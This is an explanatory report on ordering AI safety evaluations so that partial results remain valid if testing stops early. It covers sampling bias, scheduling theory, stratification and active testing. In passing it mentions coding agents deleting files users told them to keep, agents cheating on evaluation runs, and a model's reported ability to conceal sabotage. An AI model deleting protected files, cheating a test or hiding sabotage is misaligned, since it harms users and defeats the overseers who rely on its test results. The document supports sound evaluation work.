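# Ordering AI safety evaluations so that results remain usable if testing stops early

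## What a partial safety evaluation has to tell a decision maker

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a planned series of tests that measures whether, and how often, the model does something its developer or a government wants to prevent. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *Optimal stopping* that good evaluations are getting longer and more expensive, while quick release cycles leave less time to run them. A team may therefore have to stop before finishing its planned tests. The value of the completed tests depends on which ones the team ran first and what it wants to conclude from them.

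### The parts of an evaluation

A coding agent is a language model that works through a job in many steps by running commands and editing files. Its developer may worry that it will delete files the user told it to keep. To test this, an evaluator writes several hundred situations, called cases, in which deleting those files would be a convenient shortcut. Each attempt by the agent at a case is a run. Evaluators often run each case several times because language models choose their output partly at random, so results can differ between runs. After each run, a grader decides whether the protected files survived. The grader may be a short program, a person, or a second language model working from written criteria. The failure rate is the share of runs, over that set of cases, in which the grader found that the agent did the unwanted thing. If the evaluator has also planned tests for other hazards,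 such as helping with cyberattacks, all the tests together are called a suite.

Organisations use different terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a case a "task" and a run a "trial". *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. The guide also calls a run a "trial", but it calls a case a "test item" and uses "testing run" for the whole set of evaluations that a model goes through.

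Cases differ widely in how likely they are to fail. The failure rate over a set is the average of the cases' individual chances of failure, so a few dangerous cases can account for most of it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, illustrates the spread with success rates on software tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between runs only on the rest. An evaluator learns something new by repeating runs in that last group but very little by repeating the others, so repeats are a poor substitute for cases the team never reached.

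Safety evaluations can inform decisions about how to deploy a model. Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.6 under a named set of protections, its AI Safety Level 3 standard, and its published account says this decision was "informed by the testing" it describes. For a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) sums up the alignment tests by rating the risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A reader who has to act on such a brief summary needs to know what kind of claim is behind it and whether the tests got far enough to support that claim.

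### Where the cost comes from

The number of model calls a test suite needs is the number of evaluations, times the items in each, times the repetitions of each item. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from AISI, gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks (each "task" is a whole evaluation) with 1,000 items per task and five repetitions per item, which requires one million calls to a single model. Testing the previous model under the same conditions for comparison doubles that number.

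A million short answers may be affordable, but an agent run costs more than a short answer because it can take dozens of steps, each needing at least one call to the model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports prices, collected in June 2026, for running three leading models once through some common software benchmarks. One pass over the 500 cases of SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent repairs real bugs, cost between $715 and $935 depending on the model. SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark of 517 cases, cost up to $2,270.

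Those are prices for a single attempt at each case. The 21,730 agent runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), across nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. At that average, a million runs would cost about $1.8 million. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates that running the whole leaderboard eight times to measure the agents' reliability would raise the cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000.

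Most of these benchmarks measure usefulness. AISI's cyber tests are closer to a safety evaluation, and a single run still costs little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 per run, and a maximum below $60, with a budget of 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The total cost grows because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each.

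Time is often a bigger problem than money. METR launches six runs of every task, about 1,000 in all, which should in theory take about a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and human reviewers have to check runs in which the agent may have cheated. A single run can take even longer. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, the model rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI reports that one run on a large task cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, so a team with two weeks left before a release could not have finished it.

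### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the team testing the coding agent has to stop halfway and report to the people who will decide whether to release it. The team might want to make any of four statements, and stopping early affects each one differently.

"The agent deletes protected files in about 2% of runs" describes an average failure rate. After an early stop, the claim still holds if the cases the team finished resemble the ones it did not get to. Otherwise, the reported rate will be too high or too low.

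Stopping early weakens a claim that a rate is below a threshold, such as "The agent does this in fewer than 2% of runs", even when the finished cases are a fair sample, because a small number of runs can't rule out higher rates. An agent that fails in 5% of its runs will get through 20 runs without a failure about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Twenty runs without a failure are therefore weak evidence that the rate is under 2%.

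"The agent has deleted protected files" means only that the failure happened at least once, so one run is enough to establish it, provided the grader scored that run correctly. Stopping early doesn't invalidate a failure the team has already seen, but it can prevent the team from finding one.

The last kind of claim sets a limit on what the model can do, such as "the agent cannot break into a server of this type". Evaluators make such claims because a model without a dangerous ability cannot misuse it, whatever its inclinations. Stopping early especially weakens this kind of claim, because a single success in the unrun part of the evaluation would refute it. One rare success "can be the whole point of the test", as AISI writes in its account of stopping rules.

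A capability test can also stop too soon if each run's token budget is too small. In AISI's cyber evaluations, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack on a computer network, estimated at 20 hours' work for a human expert, that no model completed with less than 30 million tokens. If performance is still improving with the budget when the run ends, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. It is unclear how far this applies to other subjects. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code.

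A half-finished evaluation can give a good reason to hold a model back, because a confirmed failure stays confirmed if testing stops. It gives a much weaker reason to release the model. But a confirmed failure doesn't always prevent release. Anthropic reported more misbehaviour from Claude Opus 4.6 in some areas, including in how well it could conceal sabotage, and judged that none of it reached a level that affected the deployment assessment. Such a judgement depends on the degree and frequency of the misbehaviour, so it relies on averages and thresholds that stopping early can make unreliable.

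### A run that stops at case 600

This example uses invented numbers to show how stopping early can distort an average. A benchmark file holds 1,000 cases, and the evaluator runs each one once, in file order. The agent has a 0.5% chance of failing each of the first 600 cases, which are easy, and a 5% chance of failing each of the last 400, which are hard. A full run should produce about 3 failures from the easy cases and 20 from the hard ones, so the true failure rate is 2.3%.

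| Run stops after case | Expected failures so far | Failure rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 700 | 8 | 1.1% |
| 800 | 13 | 1.6% |
| 900 | 18 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% |

If time runs out at case 600, the team reports a rate of about 0.5%, less than a quarter of the true figure. The team could not tell from the results that this is too low. The expected rate is the same at case 600 as at case 300, so anyone watching the running rate might well conclude that it had settled. If the hard cases had come first in the file, stopping at case 600 would have given about 3.5%.

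The gap between a partial evaluation's estimate and the truth has two parts, random error and bias. Random error changes each time the evaluation is repeated, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows. For example, the easy cases might produce one failure this time and five the next. Bias keeps the same direction and size on average across repetitions. Leaving out the hard cases creates a bias that more runs of the easy ones will not reduce.

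Evaluators usually express random error with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values calculated from the data. The coverage of the method is how often its interval would contain the true value if the whole evaluation were repeated many times. For a 95% interval, this should be at least 95 times in 100. For 3 failures in 600 runs, a standard 95% interval goes from about 0.1% to 1.5%. That range is fine for the easy cases but badly wrong for the whole benchmark, where the true failure rate is 2.3%. The interval reaches 2.3% only if the easy cases produce seven or more failures, which happens about 3 times in 100, so the method's coverage for the benchmark is about 3% instead of 95%.

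Now suppose the release rule requires a failure rate below 2%. The entire interval, 0.1% to 1.5%, is below that limit, so the model passes even though its true rate is above 2%. More testing on the easy cases would make the result more misleading. If the team had run each easy case ten times, it would expect 30 failures in 6,000 runs and an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.7%, which would look more convincing, but the estimate would be just as far from the true rate.

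Real files may not be sorted this neatly, but even a careful evaluator can end up running cases in file order. AISI's *Options*, a manual page for its widely available testing software Inspect, lists one setting that caps the number of cases and another that shuffles them. Pilditch notes that shuffling is off by default. If the cases had been in random order, the expected result at case 600 would have been the correct 2.3%, with a wider interval than the full run's.

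The mistake was to present 0.5%, a good estimate of the failure rate on the first 600 cases, as the rate for all 1,000. Statisticians use the word "estimand" for the exact quantity an evaluation sets out to estimate, and evaluators leave it vague even when they finish testing. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the larger universe of similar questions. The second estimate needs a wider interval because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Stopping early adds a third possible estimand, the rate on the cases completed by then, which is rarely what the decision maker asked about.

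An evaluator has to decide what to run first, given that the team may not finish, and which claims the completed part supports if the run stops early. Official guidance offers little help with the first decision so far. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it an open question which items evaluators with limited resources should prioritise. Researchers have done more on the related problem of shortening a benchmark on purpose. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on it and defined success as a partial result that falls within a chosen tolerance of the full one at lower cost. In that work, someone selects the subset or writes the rule for selecting it. When a deadline ends a run, the subset is whichever cases ran first, so a team that wants a usable subset has to set the order before it knows where the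 run will end.

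## Choosing which evaluations to run first

In the late 1980s, researchers in AI planning began studying how to work to an uncertain deadline, because a robot could easily spend longer choosing an action than the situation allowed. They worked out how to divide limited computing time among several tasks, and when to stop computing and act. Much of that work also applies to running a suite of evaluations.

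### Procedures that can stop at any time

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals. The robot classifies more accurately the longer it analyses an image, but some objects leave it very little time. Dean and Boddy proposed that such a robot should use what they called anytime algorithms, which can pause and resume with almost no overhead, return an answer whenever they stop, and improve that answer predictably with more computing time.

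A performance profile is a curve showing how an answer's expected value improves with computing time. Many profiles show diminishing returns, rising steeply at first and then flattening. If every task has a profile like this, the scheduler can simply divide the time into small slices and give each slice to the task whose curve is steepest at that moment. Other tasks have a one-shot profile, which stays at zero until the computation finishes and then jumps to its full value. The steepest-curve rule can't choose between these tasks, because their curves are all flat until they finish.

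Both shapes occur in safety testing. If a model fails 5% of the time and the evaluator tests it on randomly chosen cases, the standard error of the estimated rate (its typical random error) is about 4.4 percentage points after 25 cases, 2.2 after 100 and 1.1 after 400. The first hundred cases therefore improve the estimate much more than the next hundred. A single agent run that takes 19 days, like the one in MirrorCode, is much closer to one-shot. A benchmark run in file order gives a result whenever it is stopped, but the result does not necessarily improve as more cases are run, as in the sorted-file example.

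### What another hour of testing is worth

A more precise estimate is only useful if it might lead to a better decision. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace this way of valuing computation to 1968, when Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good proposed it independently. Eric Horvitz developed it in the late 1980s for anytime methods, which he called flexible computation. In slightly simplified notation, the formula in Horvitz (2001), *Principles and applications of continual computation*, is:

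EVC(t) = Σⱼ pⱼ · u(rⱼ) − u(r₀) − Cost(t)

EVC stands for the expected value of computation. The current result is r₀, and u(r₀) is how well things should go if one acts on it. After a further time t, the result might be r₁, r₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The first two terms together are the expected improvement in the decision. Cost(t) is what is lost by spending that time, which for a safety team includes the computing bill and any losses from a later release. Computing should continue while the EVC is positive.

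*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applied the idea to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer is calculating the probability that she is in respiratory failure. If she is, waiting could lead to cardiac arrest. If she isn't, putting her on a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The doctor should ventilate only if the probability is above the threshold at which the two choices are equally good. In a test on a medical model with 37 variables, the gap between the upper and lower limits on a probability halved about every 36 seconds. Both limits could be on the same side of the threshold well before the calculation finished, and more precision would then not have changed the treatment.

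A release decision has thresholds too. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a harm 20 times as large as the burden of adding it. Adding the safeguard is worthwhile if the probability of the hazard is above 1 in 20, or 5%. A developer who puts the probability at 2% will release without it. A test is then valuable only if one of its possible results would raise the developer's estimate above 5%.

The best time to stop can depend heavily on the penalty for delay. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) works through a computation with diminishing returns, where the best time to stop is when the value added by another second equals the penalty for waiting that long. In the paper's example, that time was 9.16 seconds, and doubling the penalty reduced it to 2.23 seconds.

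### Small passes over the whole suite

Some procedures, called contract algorithms, need to know their time limit before they start and may return nothing useful if they stop early. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly, doubling the time limit each time, and keeping the result of the longest run that finished.

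Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, done one after another, finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 hours in total. If testing is interrupted just before hour 15, the longest finished run is the 4-hour one, but someone who knew the deadline could have spent all 15 hours on a single run. The ratio is 3.75, and it approaches 4 for longer schedules. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) calls this measure the acceleration ratio and defines it as the largest possible ratio of the elapsed time T to the length of the longest run finished by T. A computer four times as fast would make up for not knowing the deadline. This guarantee applies only after the shortest run has finished.

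Doubling the run length each time is the best choice here. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the worst-case ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4.5 for b = 1.5, 4 for b = 2 and 4.5 for b = 3. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) credits Zilberstein and colleagues with proving that no schedule of any form has a ratio below 4. A team that knows something about its deadline may do better, and *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* shows how to find the best sequence when the deadline's probability distribution is known.

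None of these papers is about safety evaluations, so applying them here is an inference. An evaluation with a planned sample size resembles a contract algorithm because the team must decide the amount of testing in advance. To make the suite interruptible, the team can run a small random sample of cases from every evaluation, then a larger one, and so on until time runs out.

Evaluators can also reuse cases from earlier passes, whereas every run in Russell and Zilberstein's setting starts from scratch. The 50 cases of a second pass can include the 25 from the first, so the team only has to run 25 new ones. If the team doubles the total sample on each pass, its last finished pass will be at least half as large as the sample it could have run in the same time, compared with a quarter if every pass started from scratch. If each pass enlarges the sample by only 25%, the last finished pass will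 be at least 80% as large.

If a suite has eight evaluations with 1,000 cases each and testing stops after 3,000 runs, a team that works through the evaluations one after another will have finished three and have no results on the other five. A team that brings every evaluation up to 25 randomly chosen cases, then 50, 100, 200 and 400, will have 400 cases from seven evaluations and 200 from the eighth. The second team has results on all eight hazards, but they are less precise than results from complete evaluations. For a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points with 400 cases and 1.5 with 200, compared with 0.7 with the full 1,000.

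A few large passes can be better than many small ones when switching between evaluations takes time. Dean and Boddy assumed that it takes none, but a team may have to set up the test environments for an agent evaluation again every time it returns to that evaluation.

### Three blocks of tests and a fixed deadline

Equal passes treat every hazard alike, though some hazards are more likely or more harmful than others. The next example, again with invented numbers, ranks three blocks of tests by their value to the release decision. Each block covers one hazard, and each hazard has its own safeguard, which costs 50 and prevents the whole loss. The tests never raise a false alarm. Without a test, the developer releases without the safeguard in each case, because the expected losses (20, 20 and 30) are all below the safeguard's cost of 50.

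A test changes the outcome only if the hazard is real and the test finds it. The developer then pays 50 for the safeguard instead of suffering the loss, which saves the loss minus 50. The value of a block is that saving multiplied by the probability of the hazard and the chance of detecting it.

| Block | Probability of hazard | Chance of detection | Loss | Hours | Value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
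| A | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1,000 | 100 | 15.2 | 0.152 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 100 | 20 | 9.0 | 0.450 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.95 | 60 | 50 | 4.75 | 0.095 |

Horvitz's formula gives the same figures. For block A, acting now has an expected loss of 20. With the test, the expected loss is 4.8, made up of 0.8 for the safeguard (a 1.6% chance of paying 50) and 4 from hazards the test misses. The gain is 20 − 4.8 = 15.2, before subtracting the cost of testing time. The last column also gives the break-even cost of an hour of testing, so block A isn't worth running if an hour costs more than 0.152.

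Ranked by value per hour, the blocks run in the order B, A, C. Horvitz proves that this kind of ranking is the best possible when the available time is unknown and each task adds value at a constant rate until it finishes. It can fail when an unfinished block is worth nothing. With exactly 100 hours, a team that starts with B has 80 hours left, which is too few for A. It can fit in C, for a total of 13.75, but A alone would have yielded 15.2. A team that didn't know the deadline would start A after B, run out of time 20 hours before A was finished, and end with a total of 9.

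Choosing indivisible blocks to fit a known deadline is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. With three blocks it is easy to try every combination, but no known method is always both fast and exact for large problems. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019), in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, prove that a related planning problem is just as hard, even when every deadline is known. In their simple example, two plans each need five minutes and six minutes remain, so the planner should spend all its time on one plan rather than split it.

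The calculation changes if the team can use results from unfinished tests. Suppose that, when a hazard is present, every hour of a test has the same chance of revealing it, which is roughly true when the cases run in random order. Each additional hour then adds less to the probability of detection. The first half of block A detects the hazard with probability 0.55, compared with 0.80 for the whole block, so half the time yields 69% of the value. The next table gives the total value after three possible stopping times, counting unfinished blocks.

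| Testing stops after | One block at a time (B, A, C) | Equal share of every block | Always the steepest curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 9.0 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| 50 hours | 16.3 | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| 100 hours | 22.8 | 23.2 | 24.3 |

The last column follows Dean and Boddy's rule. By 100 hours, the team has spent about 63 hours on A, 20 on B and 17 on C. Because all three curves flatten, this rule gives the highest total at every stopping time, so the team can use it without knowing the deadline.

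At 100 hours all three schedules reach at least 22.8, while the best choice of indivisible blocks reached only 15.2. In this example, making unfinished tests usable adds far more value than getting the order exactly right. The equal-share schedule uses no estimate of the probability or size of any loss, yet it comes within about 5% of the best total at 100 hours. At 20 hours it falls more than a quarter short. A team that expects plenty of time can therefore rely on equal passes, but one that may have to stop very early has more reason to rank its tests.

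### A deadline that could come at any moment

Sometimes a team has no release date but knows that someone could end testing at any time, perhaps because a rival has launched a model. A simple assumption is that the chance of interruption per hour, λ, stays the same however long testing has lasted. Statisticians call λ a constant hazard rate. The probability that testing continues past t hours is exp(−λt), and the average time until the interruption is 1/λ.

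Suppose that unfinished blocks are worth nothing and that two neighbouring blocks in the schedule have values v₁ and v₂ and lengths c₁ and c₂. Given that testing has lasted until the first of them starts, the expected value of running block 1 and then block 2 is

v₁·exp(−λc₁) + v₂·exp(−λ(c₁ + c₂)).

The opposite order gives

v₂·exp(−λc₂) + v₁·exp(−λ(c₁ + c₂)).

Exchanging the two has no effect on any other block, because the pair takes the same total time either way. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that block 1 should go first if

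v₁·exp(−λc₁) / (1 − exp(−λc₁)) > v₂·exp(−λc₂) / (1 − exp(−λc₂)).

Each side of the comparison depends on only one block, so each block can be scored separately as v·exp(−λc)/(1 − exp(−λc)). If a block comes just before one with a higher score, swapping the two always improves the schedule. The best order therefore runs from the highest score to the lowest.

When interruptions are rare, the score is close to v/(λc), which gives the same ranking as value per hour. When they are frequent, long blocks score relatively lower because they seldom finish. With an average of 100 hours until the interruption, the scores are 8.8 for A, 40.7 for B and 7.3 for C, so the order is still B, A, C. With an average of 50 hours, they are 2.4, 18.3 and 2.8, so C moves ahead of A. A and C swap places at an average of about 63 hours. At 50 hours, the choice between them makes little difference, since B, C, A is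 worth 7.7 and B, A, C is worth 7.6.

This ranking suits interruptions that come without warning. It is the wrong model for a fixed release date, because the chance of having to stop is almost zero until that date arrives. The knapsack calculation fits that case better.

### Where the estimates go wrong

One shortcut is to consider only the next test and run it if it is worth the resources it uses. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied this approach to the board game Othello, deciding whether to take each search step by valuing it as if it were the last. Their program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. They also showed that the assumption that each step is the last doesn't hold in general.

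Safety tests can easily be worth more together than separately. Suppose that the test for hazard A has two parts, and each independently produces a warning 80% of the time if the hazard is present and 40% of the time if it isn't. The developer starts with a 2% probability that the hazard is present and will add the safeguard if that rises above 5%. One warning raises it to only 3.9%, so the first part has no value on its own. Two warnings raise it to 7.5%, and the developer adds the safeguard. Allowing for false alarms, the two parts together are worth 4.3, but a team that looks only one step ahead would never run the first part.

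*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the full value of computation in a way that avoids this mistake, by assuming that one continues in the best way after the next step. This value is often impractical to calculate exactly. However, Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a one-step calculation favours continuing, the best policy would also continue. A team can therefore trust a one-step calculation that favours more testing, but one that favours stopping may be wrong.

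The loss from stopping too soon can be large. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) compared stopping rules on a program that searches for short routes through 50 to 90 cities. With performance profiles compiled in advance, a rule that looked one step ahead lost between 34% and 57% of the utility on average. A rule that looked further ahead lost less than 4%. For evaluations, the simplest remedy is to value a block of tests as a whole.

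Performance profiles are another weak point. Svegliato and colleagues note that compiling one often requires solving more than a thousand problems, and that the work must be repeated if the algorithm, the problem or the system changes. A new model is such a change, so a profile from its predecessor is a guess. The researchers instead fitted a curve to the current run's progress, which did better than the compiled profiles in the route experiments. A small first pass over a suite could similarly show how long the cases take and which failures are common, but it would provide little information about a hazard as rare as A.

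People will also disagree about the size of the losses, and a larger loss doesn't always make a test more valuable. If A's loss is 300 instead of 1,000, the test's value falls to 4 and A drops to last place. The value peaks at 39.2 for a loss of 2,500, where the developer is undecided about adding the safeguard. At 10,000 it is 9.2, which is also lower than at 1,000. With a loss that large, the developer should add the safeguard if there is no test, so testing is useful only because a clean result might justify leaving it out. Above 12,300 the value is zero, because the safeguard would be worth having even after a clean result. A very severe hazard may therefore call for an immediate safeguard, with the testing time going to hazards where the decision is still open.

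Adding up the values of separate blocks means assuming that the decisions are independent, as Dean and Boddy did for their robot. If one safeguard dealt with both hazards A and B, finding B would be enough to justify it, and the test for A would no longer affect that decision.

Planning also takes time that could go to testing. Horvitz and Breese include in the total both the time spent planning and the time spent deciding how much to plan. Horvitz and colleagues suggest working out a policy in advance when calculating the value of each step during the run would take too long. A safety team can agree on rough probabilities and losses before the new model arrives. The numbers need not be exact, because only the order matters. B's value per hour is almost three times A's, so B would still come first even if the team had overestimated B's value by a factor of two.

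### Choosing among configurations of a model

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) applies the value of computation directly to language models, though for a different decision, namely which of many configurations is best. A configuration might be a particular model with a particular prompt and settings. Testing all of them on every question in a benchmark is expensive, and most turn out to be poor choices.

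GittinsEval estimates each configuration's average score and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. It uses both, along with the price of further testing, to calculate a Gittins index, which is how good the best alternative would have to be before it made sense to stop testing that configuration. The index is higher for configurations that look promising, have uncertain scores or are cheap to test. The method runs the next batch of questions on the configuration with the highest index. If testing stops early, it recommends the configuration with the highest estimated score after subtracting one standard deviation, which penalizes configurations it has barely tested.

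Xie and colleagues tested the method on stored answers from four benchmarks, with between 103 and 1,500 configurations each. It often found a configuration almost as good as the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything, and its stopping rule usually ended testing at between 1% and 10% of that cost. On some subjects with few questions, other methods did slightly better. Xie and colleagues also used these benchmarks to set the parameter that trades cost against quality, so a team with a new benchmark might save less.

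These savings don't carry over to measuring risk. GittinsEval saves money by doing less testing on configurations that are unlikely to win, which leaves their scores poorly measured. A safety team needs to know how often the model it plans to release fails, and ranking first doesn't show whether that rate is 0.1% or 3%. The method could help earlier, when a developer is choosing among versions of a safeguard.

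It is also guaranteed to be optimal only if a configuration must complete the full benchmark before it can be chosen. Hay and colleagues give an example without that requirement, in which no fixed score for each option can produce the best order, because that order depends on the value of a known fallback. Option 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 either 0.25 or 1.75, all equally likely. Each check subtracts 0.2 from the final value. If the fallback is worth 0, option 2 is the natural choice, and only checking option 1 could change it. If the fallback is worth 1, checking option 2 first is better, because a bad result would now lead to a different choice.

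Release decisions resemble this example because a developer can release a model without running every evaluation. The best test to run next can therefore depend on what the developer would do without its result, so a team should revisit its ranking when a safeguard becomes cheaper or the release plan changes.

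## Ordering the cases within one evaluation

Once a team has decided how much time an evaluation gets, it still has to put the cases in some order.

### Random order

The simplest safe choice is to shuffle the cases before the first run and then work through the list without repeating any. Every possible set of 600 cases is then equally likely to fill the first 600 places, and the same is true for any other number, so the completed cases are a random sample of the whole benchmark wherever the run stops. The team doesn't need to know its deadline in advance, as long as the results don't influence when testing stops.

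If the team shuffles the earlier 1,000-case file, with its 600 easy cases (0.5% failures) and 400 hard ones (5%), the first 600 cases contain about 360 easy and 240 hard ones, and the estimate centres on the true rate of 2.3%. Its standard error is

√[ p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N) ]

where p is the failure rate, n the number of completed cases and N the number in the file. Without the last factor, the standard error would be 0.61 percentage points. That factor is called the finite-population correction. It allows for the fact that the team has already seen 60% of the file, so only the other 40% can pull the full result away from the estimate. With the correction, the standard error is 0.39 points, and a typical 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 3.1%. The model, which passed the 2% release limit in file order, would now rarely do so.

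The correction applies to the failure rate on these 1,000 cases, but the team has to leave it out when estimating the rate on similar cases outside the file. If the plan includes several runs per case, the team should finish one shuffled pass over all the cases before starting the repeats.

### Splitting the cases into groups

Shuffling doesn't use what the team already knows about the cases. If the team can tell beforehand which cases are likely to be hard, it can divide the benchmark into groups (strata) by expected difficulty, shuffle each group separately, and decide how many runs each group should get.

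The best split, known as Neyman allocation, gives each stratum runs in proportion to N × σ, where N is the number of cases in the stratum and σ is the standard deviation of their results. For a result that is either a failure or not, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. N × σ is 600 × 0.071, or about 42, for the easy stratum and 400 × 0.218, or about 87, for the hard stratum. About 33% of the runs should therefore go to the easy cases and 67% to the hard ones. A hard case is ten times as likely to fail as an easy one but only about three times as likely to be in the sample, because σ grows roughly with the square root of p when failure rates are small.

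The team can no longer estimate the failure rate by dividing failures by runs, because the sample contains too many hard cases. Each completed case has to count for the number of cases it represents, a method called inverse-probability weighting. After 300 runs, the team has completed about 100 of the 600 easy cases and 200 of the 400 hard ones. An easy case had a one-in-six chance of selection, so it counts for six, and a hard case had a one-in-two chance, so it counts for two. If the team has seen one failure among the easy cases and nine among the hard ones, it estimates 6 + 18 = 24 failures in the whole file of 1,000 cases, or 2.4%. Dividing failures by runs would give about 3.3%.

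Ignoring the finite-population correction, Neyman allocation reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by about 25% compared with simple random sampling, so the team could reach the same precision with about a quarter fewer runs. Nearly all of this gain comes from the uneven split. Sampling the same two strata in proportion to their sizes, 60% easy and 40% hard, would reduce the variance by only 2%. The uneven split also produces about 50% more failures per run, which helps a team that wants to know whether a failure can happen at all.

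To keep these advantages wherever the run stops, the team has to mix the strata in the right proportions from the start. A simple rule is to take the next case from whichever stratum is furthest behind its planned share. If one third of the cases are easy and two thirds are hard, this produces the repeating pattern hard, easy, hard. With two strata, the rule always keeps each within half a case of its plan. The table compares this order with a plain shuffle, this time including the finite-population correction.

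| Run stops after case | Standard error, plain shuffle | Standard error, interleaved strata |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.13 points | 0.95 points |
| 300 | 0.72 points | 0.58 points |
| 600 | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| 900 | 0.16 points | 0.08 points |

By case 600, the interleaved order has covered all 400 hard cases, so the only remaining uncertainty is about the easy cases, which rarely fail.

Nobody knows σ before running the tests. A small first pass gives a rough value, but a stratum with no failures in that pass would have an estimated σ of zero and get no further runs. Each stratum therefore needs a guaranteed minimum number of runs. Another option is to use a smaller model to estimate which cases are difficult. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a small model answer every question ten times and measured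 how much its answers differed in meaning. They put the questions on which it always gave the same answer into one stratum and divided the rest into four, from least to most varied. They used the small model's consistency within each stratum as a substitute for σ, and added a constant so that no stratum would get too few runs.

Across four benchmarks of academic and visual questions, this method needed between 15% and 28% fewer labelled answers than random sampling to reach the same error. On one benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the runs among the same five strata. Dividing them equally or in proportion to stratum size reduced the squared error to 91% of random sampling's. Their approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 84%, and using the larger model's true σ reduced it to 83%. As in the 1,000-case example, grouping the cases helped little until the allocation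 accounted for how much results varied within each group.

A bad guess about difficulty can make the result less precise but does not bias it. Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is correct on average for any choice of strata and any allocation fixed in advance, provided every stratum gets at least one run. If the new model failed 2.3% of the time in both the "easy" and "hard" groups, sending two thirds of the runs to the "hard" group would make the variance 32% higher than under simple random sampling, again ignoring the correction. The team in the example is risking that loss for a gain of 25%.

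### Active testing

Active testing extends this idea by giving every case its own chance of selection. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Active Testing* (2021) for models whose answers are easy to collect but take a lot of work to check, as when a specialist has to examine each one. A second model, the surrogate, first predicts how badly the tested model will do on each case. This expected loss can simply be the probability of failure. The evaluator turns the predictions into selection probabilities, with higher probabilities for cases with higher expected loss. The evaluator then draws one case at random using these probabilities and records the probability it had. After seeing the result, the evaluator may retrain the surrogate before drawing the next case. When the budget runs out, a weighted average corrects for the uneven selection.

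The estimate, called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), is

R̂ = (1/M) Σₘ vₘLₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1 ]

N is the number of cases available, and M is the number the evaluator plans to test. Lₘ is the loss on the case drawn at step m (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), and qₘ is the probability of drawing that case at that step. If all the remaining cases are equally likely to be drawn, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), every weight is 1, and the formula gives the ordinary average. The weights are also all 1 if the evaluator tests every case.

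Suppose the evaluator plans to test 100 of the 1,000 cases and makes each hard case three times as likely to be drawn as each easy one. On the first draw, q is 1/600 for a hard case and 1/1,800 for an easy one. The formula gives a hard case a weight of 0.64 and an easy case a weight of 1.72. The easy case counts for more because it was less likely to be drawn. The average weight over all possible draws is 1.

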